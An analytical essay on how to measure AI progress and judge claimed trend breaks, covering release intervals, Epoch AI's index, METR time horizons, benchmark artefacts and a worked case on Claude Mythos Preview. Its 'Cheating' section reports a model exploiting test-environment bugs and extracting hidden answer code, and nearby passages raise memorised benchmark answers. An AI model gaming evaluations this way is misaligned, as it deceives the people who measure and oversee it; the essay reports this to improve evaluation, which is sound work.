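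People cite the unreliable measures. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, while GPT-4 led for about a year. It gives two explanations for the difference: GPT-4 was far ahead when it came out, and competition has become much fiercer since. The index scores somewhat support the first explanation. GPT-4 was about 3 points above the trend for non-reasoning models, or half a year early, though its score is uncertain by more than 3 points. Neither explanation requires a change in the pace of research.

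### How release intervals changed up to 2026

Releases have become more frequent. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship models from seven developers, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. He found 8 releases in the rest of 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average interval fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025, and 23 releases in half a year is about one every eight days.

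For OpenAI and Anthropic together, the interval between releases fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). The article also repeats Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque's prediction that a new model will come out every day by early 2027.

Sullivan reports that Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to late September, while OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51. The second-half figures cover less than twelve weeks, so one release more or fewer would change them a lot. Sullivan adds that the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed during the year at either company. Many of the extra releases were cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing model, and they lowered prices without advancing the frontier much. For example, GPT-6 Sol and Luna brought the advances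 of GPT-6 Astra to faster and cheaper models, and Claude Opus 5.5 roughly matched Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks.

The highest Epoch AI score rose at 12.6 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and at 15.0 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By Segreto's count, flagship releases were coming about twice as often, but the top score was rising only about a fifth faster, a difference small enough to be noise. If Mostaque's daily model arrives, it will reflect how companies divide up their products more than how fast AI is improving.

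### The long wait for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people judged the progress over those 29 months by the difference they noticed on the day GPT-5 came out, and were disappointed. *New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. *Obsolete* objected that these articles compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas people in 2023 had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

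A fairer test compares each numbered model with the one before it:

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 34 months | 29 months |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44% to 86% | a few points more |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0% to 67% | 67% to 93% |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 36 times longer | 25 times longer |
| Capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues | about 0.6 units | about 1 unit |

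The *New Scientist* reporter relied on the first two benchmarks. A model that starts at 86% on MMLU can't gain another 42 points, so neither benchmark could have shown a second gain of the same size. On SWE-bench Verified, which was too hard for the older models, the score rose from 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo to 65% for GPT-5.

The time horizons, which Epoch AI took from METR, grew slightly faster in the second period than in the first. In the first, they increased 36-fold over 34 months, which is 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. In the second, they increased 25-fold over 29 months, which is 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. Obsolete concedes that the time horizons suggest a relative slowdown, but the second jump looks smaller because its period was five months shorter.

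Ho and colleagues measured a larger second jump even without that correction. They started from text-davinci-001, a later version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions, so their first jump is smaller than it would be from the original model. Epoch AI also warns that no single objective measure covers such a long period. For some benchmarks, it had no score for the first GPT-4 and had to use a later version's, so it probably understates the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

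Users already had most of that gain before GPT-5 came out. Nine other models set records on Epoch AI's index between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the last of them o3-pro, two months before GPT-5. The top score rose by 23.8 points over the 29 months, and GPT-5 added 2.5 of them. At the usual pace for reasoning models, two months should bring a little over 2 points, so GPT-5 was on trend. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have named o3 "GPT-5", and the same research would then have looked like a leap.

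The reports of diminishing returns in late 2024 had a similar weakness. OpenAI's best-known model at the time was GPT-4o, and its November 2024 version scored only 0.6 points more than the May version, so someone who followed only that model would have seen almost no progress. But o1-mini, which scored more than 7 points higher, had been out since September, and the full o1 followed in December. Pre-training may indeed have begun to yield less, as GPT-4.5 later seemed to confirm, but the reports were a poor guide to the frontier because developers were getting their gains from reasoning models instead.

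The misreading of GPT-5 reached policymakers quickly. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", and an AI safety advocate remarked that people in Washington already widely saw the model as a failure.

### Pauses, restricted models and missing data

There was another apparent lull in the summer of 2026, when Epoch AI's index went twelve weeks without a new record after Claude Fable 5. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, but that the White House planned to vet frontier models before wide release.

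The lull had several possible causes. Altman said that a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. He also mentioned the holidays. Research might also have gone slowly for a few months. The lull was not exceptional, since the wait between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been longer, at 104 days. Two models released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, came within 1.5 points of the record. Then Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, which some people called a watershed, according to Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?*. Steady progress with late releases would also produce a lull followed by a burst.

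Companies announce some of their pauses publicly. Around the start of September, Anthropic announced that it was temporarily changing its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the frontier needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc slowdowns. He was thinking of safety, but predictable pauses would also help analysts, who can correct for a delay only if they know when it began and ended.

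On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it paused the general release of new frontier models. The delay and the pause affect a trend differently.

The trend rises 14 points a year, so a six-week training delay will put an otherwise unchanged model about 1.6 points below the line. The actual shortfall may be less, because Anthropic is continuing research at a smaller scale and may have better methods by the time it starts the run.

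The release pause leaves capability alone and hides it. Suppose a developer improves by 15 points a year, finishes a model every two months, and releases nothing between month 2 and month 8:

| Month | Best internal model | Best released model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 102.5 | 102.5 |
| 4 | 105 | 102.5 |
| 6 | 107.5 | 102.5 |
| 8 | 110 | 110 |

Public progress stops for four months, then seems to run at 45 points a year for two months. If the developer instead ends the pause by releasing the model it finished in month 4, that model is 5 points below the trend and the slowdown looks real.

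A pause at one company may barely affect the industry-wide frontier. Of the 13 records that reasoning models had set on Epoch AI's index by August 2026, ten were OpenAI's, two Google DeepMind's and one Anthropic's. A trend fitted only to Anthropic's models would show the full effect of a pause at Anthropic, but an industry-wide trend would show much less unless other companies paused too.

Models that a developer offers only to selected customers can also lack scores. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released this way in April 2026, is missing from Epoch AI's September list of scores. A trend for Anthropic based on that list shows Claude Opus 4.7, with a score of 155.9, as the company's best model that month. The AI co-mathematician, which Google DeepMind announced in May, is marked as unreleased in Epoch AI's data and has no score.

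Testers also add delays. METR, which doesn't test every model, added Gemini 3 Pro to its time-horizon chart on 3 February 2026, eleven weeks after the model's release. The most recent part of the chart is therefore often incomplete, and a model may be missing only because METR hasn't finished testing it.

### Correcting for the dates

The most direct remedy is to date models by the end of their training. Developers rarely publish that date, although METR had access to data about internal models for its November 2026 analysis of Anthropic. When the date is unavailable, an analyst can calculate the residual twice, once at the release date and once at the earliest date by which the model is known to have existed. If the model stands out at both dates, its timing doesn't explain the residual. o3 stands out only at the earlier date. The models used to fit the trend line need the same treatment,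 because a line based on release dates makes any model dated by its training look ahead of the trend. Release dates are still the right choice for predicting when customers will have a given capability.

Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences between companies' release habits. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the same 615 business questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.9%, GPT-4.1 80.7%, GPT-5 84.9% and GPT-5.4 87.2%. The first gain was four times as large as the second. But if the GPT-4 Turbo version was the one from April 2024, the first gap was a year and the second under four months, so the gains per month were similar, at 1.4 and 1.1 points. The last gain was slower, at 0.3 points a month. Part of this slowdown may be because scores were nearing the maximum, since GPT-5.4 still scored only 47.6% under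 a stricter marking scheme that counts only complete answers.

The family has to be broad enough to include the models the developer is mainly working on. In late 2024, a family limited to GPT-4o versions would have excluded OpenAI's reasoning models, which accounted for most of its progress.

Daily interpolation, which Epoch AI uses in one of its four series, corrects for the number of releases by joining each record to the next with a straight line. In Lewis's thought experiment, the single release and the hundred evenly spaced upgrades then give the same series. The method can't correct for a late release, since it takes the date of each record as given. It also can't extend the series past the latest record, because there is no later one to join it to. Carrying that record forward as a flat line would assume that progress has stopped.

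It is safer to treat the period after the last release as unknown. The developer's best model scores at least as high as the last public score, and could score well above it. By the end of the summer lull the public record was almost 3 points below the trend, but an analyst had no grounds to assume that the companies' best internal models were also that far below it. When a new model appears, the analyst can calculate the average pace across the whole gap. In the pause example, the gain from month 2 to month 8 is 7.5 points in half a year, or the correct 15 points a year. The analyst can't tell from the releases alone whether progress was even within that time.

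The reason for a gap also matters. A gap is evidence of a slowdown if the company held a model back because it performed poorly, but of a hidden advance if the company or a government held it back because it was dangerously capable. A delay for a holiday or a planned share listing is little evidence of either. Unless the developer credibly explains the delay, an analyst should treat both a slowdown and a hidden advance as possible until the next model arrives.

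## Checking whether a jump comes from the benchmark

Even with the right date, a new model's residual can be wrong if its score is mismeasured. A measurement error creates a false jump, or hides a real one, only if it affects the newest models differently from older ones. If a test overstates every model's time horizon by 20%, the trend line rises along with the new model's score and the residual stays the same. Errors often do affect the newest models differently, because their scores depend on the hardest tasks, which are few and whose difficulty is least certain.

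### Changed tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced the 170 tasks behind its time horizons with a set of 228, which it called Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, but their horizons had:

| Model | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) | Change |
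|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new tasks, the older models' results fell and the recent models' results rose, which makes the trend steeper. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 25-fold on the old tasks and 61-fold on the new ones.

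METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so part of the change in doubling time could come from comparing different sets of models. A line through just the six models in the table gives a doubling time of 172 days on the old tasks and 137 days on the new ones. This 20% drop is almost the same as in METR's own comparison, so the choice of models explains very little. METR also switched to new testing software, but three models that it ran on the new tasks with both the old and new software got nearly the same horizons. The remaining explanations are the change in tasks and some noise from rerunning the tests. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

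The easiest way to get a false jump is to compare scores from different versions of the benchmark. Comparing o3's 94 minutes on the old tasks with GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new ones would suggest a 2.3-fold gain, when the gain is 1.5-fold on the old tasks and 1.8-fold on the new ones. An analyst can catch this error by checking whether the older model's score has also changed.

### Too few hard tasks

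Once models outgrow an ordinary benchmark, their scores no longer show further progress. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, and that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. A time horizon estimate, by contrast, can rise sharply when a model solves nearly every task. METR can locate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if the model fails some tasks. With too few failures, the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues past the longest task.

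METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The intervals were already very wide below that level. Lee reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, so the estimate alone can't establish that a model came six months early. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

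*How to game the METR plot* had made a similar complaint about the 2025 results, which it traced to just 14 tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the easiest tasks add almost no information about a model as strong as Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. It calls for tasks that take people 16 hours to five days. These would be expensive, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, and one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Even in the current set, METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

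The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same problem with its tests of hacking skills. The longest of its narrow cyber tasks takes a person 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed on the longest tasks almost every time.

A comparison between two models that took the same test is more precise than their separate intervals suggest. METR's intervals describe how far an estimate might move if METR drew a new set of tasks, but an unusually easy or hard set tends to move both models' estimates in the same direction. An analyst can account for this by resampling the tasks many times, recomputing both horizons each time, and looking at the range of the ratio between them. This doesn't help if the stronger model passes nearly every task.

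### Errors in the analysis

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR explains that the procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated the growth between them.

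It did not create the jump to Opus 4.6. The figure for Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to 293, and the jump between the two models shrank from 2.7-fold to 2.45-fold.

Reasonable analysis choices can matter more than mistakes. METR tried eleven other ways of turning success rates into a horizon, and some reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Using the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

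The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% under METR's standard type of curve, although METR can't rule out that the true effect is zero. The correction makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5. If the correction is right, the error mainly inflates the latest models' horizons, which would look like a recent acceleration.

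### Cheating

A model can also pass a task without doing it. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

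| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress. A tester who never read the transcripts would have reported the highest figure.

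Each of the three rules can bias the result. Counting cheating attempts as failures could hide a real advance, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. Relying on the trend is reasonable for a safety judgement, but an analyst testing whether the model broke the trend can't use the trend as evidence.

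The scoring method can also decide which model leads. Smith, writing for gentic.news, reports that METR's result for GPT-5.4 was 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it was allowed. The first figure is less than half of Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and the second would have been a record.

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag attempts that may involve cheating, and several people then review the flagged transcripts. This method can miss cheating, so an unexpected jump in successes on long tasks is a good reason to read more transcripts.

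### Tasks the model may have seen

If test questions or answers get into a model's training data, its score may reflect memory more than ability. This contamination produces a false jump when the new model has seen tasks that older models had not. An analyst can look for it by comparing scores on public and private tasks.

About 15% of METR's tasks are public. For most models, leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0 to 100% on one of these tasks, and from 25 or 50% to between 86 and 100% on three others.

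Contamination probably doesn't explain this result. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks require code that performs as well as possible, and Opus 4.6 is good at other tasks of that kind. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a time-horizon estimate.

The jump still looks much smaller on the private tasks alone. If Opus 4.5's horizon stays near 293 minutes on those tasks, the step to Opus 4.6 is about 1.5-fold instead of 2.45-fold. At one doubling every 131 days, the trend predicts about the same gain over the ten weeks between the two releases.

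### Token budgets and agent software

Testers limit how many tokens an agent can read and write, and longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones where a better model would stand out.

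AISI compared limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task on its cyber tests. At the higher limit, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, and the best models' 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, so the lower limit had understated progress. The size of the effect is uncertain because 14 hours is longer than any task in AISI's narrow cyber set.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a more controlled experiment. It tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with the same prompts, agent software and budgets. At large budgets, the newer models usually scored higher, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, more tokens hardly helped any model.

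Giving only the new model a large token budget can produce a false jump. If a developer runs its new model with 50 million tokens and compares the result with older models' published scores at 2.5 million, part of the measured difference comes from the extra tokens. Testing every model at the same small budget is fairer in one sense, but it can hide a real gain. It is better to test the old and new models at several matched budgets and check whether the gap is still growing at the largest one.

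METR's results are less sensitive to these choices. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising Opus 4.5's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. The lower limit was already three times AISI's. METR also compared its own simple agent software with the developers' coding products. Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's software in 50.7% of resamples, about what chance would give, and GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

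### A tilted index

The checks so far apply mostly to single releases, but Gregory Lewis thinks the overall acceleration reported for 2024 may be partly or wholly an artefact of the benchmarks.

The skills that the Epoch Capabilities Index measures depend on which benchmarks it includes. Suppose models have only two skills, knowledge and reasoning, and every year knowledge improves by 5 points and reasoning by 15. An index that weights them equally rises by 10 points a year. If benchmark designers then focus on reasoning and its weight rises to 90%, the index rises by 14 points a year. The slope ratio is 1.4, although neither skill is improving any faster.

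Something like this happened in 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived alongside many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, so their scores rise more steeply with capability. The ratio is about 2 when the fit doesn't pull all the slopes towards zero. Benchmarks that favour the newer models' strengths would produce this pattern, because the fit would treat that advantage as extra capability in the models and extra discrimination in the benchmarks.

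METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, but Lewis doubts that they independently confirm it. METR's suite combines three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes one set as 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Most of the longer tasks come from another set, HCAST. Lewis calculates that the short tasks make up about the first quarter of the total score, and that scores began to rise faster at about the point where models had finished the short ones.

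He gives a plausible reason for the change of pace between the short tasks and the long ones. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that must all succeed, so a small gain per step becomes a large gain on the whole task, as with all-or-nothing marking. Steady improvement therefore looks slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones. This would also explain why turning Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks into passes lowers its horizon, since the single curve can then follow the steeper set of tasks.

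The dates match this explanation less well. The short tasks take at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4's horizon was already several minutes in March 2023, a year and a half before the breakpoint that Epoch AI found in the time horizons. The explanation holds only if failures on easy tasks kept distorting the fit long after frontier models' horizons had passed the length of the short tasks.

### Weighing the artefact against Epoch AI's evidence

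Lewis's discrimination ratio of 1.5 to 2 is close to the slope ratios that Epoch AI and others reported, but the two are not directly comparable. The index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark so that steeper benchmarks won't inflate the models' scores. Steeper benchmarks could account for the whole acceleration only if that correction failed badly. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because he would see the same pattern if the benchmarks had become more discriminating and the index had properly corrected for it. He also notes that testers have concentrated on recent models, which could make much easier benchmarks look less discriminating.

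Some of Epoch AI's findings fit both accounts. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models would predict scores best whether reasoning models really improved faster or the tests had come to favour them. Epoch AI's mathematics-only index is harder for Lewis to explain, because it also accelerated and a shift from other subjects to mathematics can't be the cause. He replies that the index's only benchmark from before 2024 discriminates 30 to 40% less than the later ones, and that the acceleration looks smaller than in the main index. He adds that he may be seeing what he wants to see.

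WeirdML, where Epoch AI found no acceleration, is the closest thing to a control. It is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, so its mix of skills can't have shifted as Lewis describes. But Epoch AI can also explain the steady pace, because developers have not focused their recent training on WeirdML's conditions.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons for models from GPT-4, at 24 minutes in June 2023, to Opus 4.6, at 38 hours in February 2026, and finds that they double about every five months. A line that starts at GPT-4 and rises at that rate reaches 3.2 hours in September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had an estimated horizon of 6.2 hours, almost five months ahead of the line. By April 2025 the line had reached 8.4 hours, which matched the estimate for OpenAI's o4-mini. So on these tasks, the first reasoning model brought some progress forward,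 and the old pace then continued. The line's starting point is uncertain, because the interval for GPT-4 runs from 4 to 51 minutes.

The evidence for a jump with the first reasoning models is stronger than the evidence for a lasting doubling of the pace. The jump appears even on WeirdML, while the size of the later acceleration depends on indexes whose benchmarks changed at about the same time. That change probably made a real acceleration in mathematics and coding look larger, but nobody has measured by how much.

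Three more tests could help show whether the bend comes from the benchmarks. Epoch AI or Lewis could refit the index twice, once with only the benchmarks from before 2024 and once with only the later ones. If the bend appeared both times, the new benchmarks could not have caused it. Lewis did not try this because so little data would remain that noise might hide a real bend. METR could fit its trend to HCAST alone, using models from before and after 2024, which would remove any effect of combining HCAST with the short tasks. The most informative test would be to give every frontier model since 2022 a fixed set of reasoning tasks with a very wide range of difficulty. Scores would follow a straight line if reasoning had been improving quickly all along, as it had on Lewis's account, but would bend if reasoning itself sped up in 2024.

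### A checklist for a new release

1. Fixed tasks: score the new model and several older ones on the same version of the test. If the older scores have moved since they were first published, fit the trend again before computing a residual.
2. Fixed budget: use the same agent software and the same series of token limits for every model, and mark cheating by the same rule. Report the residual at each limit.
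3. Removal of benchmark families: leave out one group of related tasks at a time. A surplus that depends on one family, as Opus 4.6's largely depended on RE-Bench, is a gain in that kind of work.
4. Unseen tasks: repeat the comparison on private tasks, or on tasks written after the developer finished training the model.
5. A metric the developer did not optimise: look for the surplus in work that computers can't easily mark. METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 found progress 1.9 times as fast on the company's own index, but warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

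## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its test results, describes a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores and an upward bend in the trend on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic has published scores on that index for several later models, so this is one of the few claimed trend breaks that outsiders can follow from the first report onwards.

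### How Anthropic measured the trend

Anthropic's index, the AECI, uses Epoch AI's method with a different mix of benchmarks. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few benchmarks and models link the public and internal results, so an AECI score can't be compared with a public score.

Anthropic scores each configuration of a model separately, for example with and without written-out reasoning, and keeps the highest score. It then drops every Claude model that didn't beat all earlier ones and fits a line that bends once to the rest. Anthropic tried placing the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the slope after the bend ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it.

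Anthropic also checked the result in two ways. First, it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. The card's conclusion is more cautious: the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Second, Anthropic refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then. This was to test whether every record had looked like a trend break at release, which was possible because a new model's score rests on few comparisons at first. The card gives no figures for either check.

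The larger problem was that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the result depended mostly on the few harder ones. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

### Why the latest breakpoint gives the largest ratio

The ratio is highest with the bend at Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview is then the only later model and the line has to rise by the whole surplus in the 61 days between the two releases. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the line has 134 days to rise, and Opus 4.6 makes it less steep.

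A one-off jump would produce this pattern without any lasting change of pace. Suppose the old trend rises by 13.6 points a year, Opus 4.6 is exactly on it and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it (Anthropic's later figures for the trend and the surplus). With the earlier line held fixed, the best-fitting slopes after the bend are about 26 and 48 points a year:

| Bend placed at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Ratio reported | Ratio from a pure jump |
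|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The reported ratios are therefore poor evidence of an acceleration. They vary widely mostly because the fits spread the same surplus over different lengths of time. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview one month after Opus 4.6 instead of two, the highest ratio would have been even larger. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the new slope would continue.

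### How many months early

Nine days later, Anthropic gave more usable figures in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A straight line through eight record-setting Claude models, ending with Opus 4.6, rises by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so the model came about five months ahead of the trend.

Others reported larger numbers from Anthropic's data. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* described the model as about six months of progress in two. The highest slope ratio, 4.3 times the normal pace, suggests 8.6 months of ordinary progress over the same two months. These figures are larger mostly because they include the two months that passed after Opus 4.6, while the five-month figure counts only the lead over the trend.

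| Reading | Progress since Opus 4.6 | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 a year | 7.1 months | 5.1 months |
| About 8 points gained on the April chart, at 15.5 a year | 6.2 months | 4.2 months |
| 4.3 times the normal pace for two months | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |

The last two rows are still inconsistent, although both come from the April chart. A slope of 67.4 points a year adds about 11 points in 61 days, but the chart shows a gap of about 8, with Opus 4.6 at roughly 153 and Mythos Preview at roughly 161. Anthropic may have plotted Mythos Preview at an earlier date than its announcement, but it has not explained the difference.

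The yearly rate also fell from more than 15 points in the first card to 13.6 in the second. Todd had heard that Anthropic assigned 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it set the scale, and correcting this could explain some of the change. Stretching or shrinking the scale changes the jump and the trend by the same factor, so it wouldn't affect the lead in months.

The five-month lead is uncertain for other reasons too. Anthropic's June card gives Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If we treat the trend line as exact, that interval implies a lead of about three to nine months. This range is probably too narrow, because the score interval comes from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and refits that share most of their data tend to agree. For a simple average, this method gives an interval only half as wide as the standard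 one.

How unusual a surplus of 5.8 points is also depends on how closely earlier models followed the line. With eight evenly spaced releases, the 95% margin for the next one is about 3.1 times the standard deviation of the earlier models' scatter around the line. A 5.8-point surplus would therefore be unusual if that standard deviation was below about 1.9 points. Anthropic calls the earlier trend steady but hasn't published the scatter.

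The size of the lead also depends on which date is used. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February. Measured from then, the lead would be six and a half months, if that version was already as capable as the final one. But the trend line uses public release dates for the other models, and the public couldn't use a model of this class until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Measured from that date, Mythos Preview's score would be only three months ahead of the line.

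### Against other companies' models

Anthropic's chart contains only Claude models, so it can't show whether the industry's frontier jumped. Epoch AI has no public index score for Mythos Preview, but *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis from May 2026, estimated one in three ways:

| Method | Estimated public score | Months ahead of the industry trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's code and the benchmarks it shares with the system card | 160.35 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
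| Converting Anthropic's scores to the public scale | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |
| A modified set with SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding test | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |

Epoch AI's own data support the same conclusion. The trend line that predicted Fable 5's score in June was at about 159.4 on 7 April. The highest of the three estimates is 2 points above that, within the 95% margin of about 3 points.

Todd guesses that the model is five months ahead on one index but only one or two on the other because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while the public one depends more on mathematics at the top. That may explain part of the gap, but a reader of his essay replied that the public estimate he cited was converted from Anthropic's scores. If so, both estimates use the same benchmarks and differ only in the trend line they are compared with. Opus 4.6 had a public score of 155.2, behind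 the industry's best, so Anthropic could gain several months on its own trend largely by catching up.

A surplus can also depend heavily on one test. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which *How good is Mythos?* puts ten months ahead of the trend. Scores had barely risen for nearly a year, so even a modest gain put a model many months ahead. OpenAI had also audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that about 82 (59.4%) were flawed enough to make an honest solution extremely difficult or impossible. To score 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of those 82, which suggests that it had memorised some answers. Anthropic says in its card that memorisation is not the main explanation for the improvement.

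The model was about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. That test is meant to be harder to memorise than the older one, but Anthropic's own detector found more signs of memorisation on it. The model was just over a month ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released within a month, scored slightly higher on tests of web research and of work in a computer terminal.

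METR's time horizon estimate is too uncertain to show how large the jump was. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate was 12 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, going from 12 to 16 hours takes about 55 days, so 16 hours would be ordinary progress for the time between the two releases. At 55 hours the model would have made more than nine months of progress, and at 8.5 it would be worse than Opus 4.6. Todd had used the AECI score to predict about 40 hours, and that prediction is also inside the interval.

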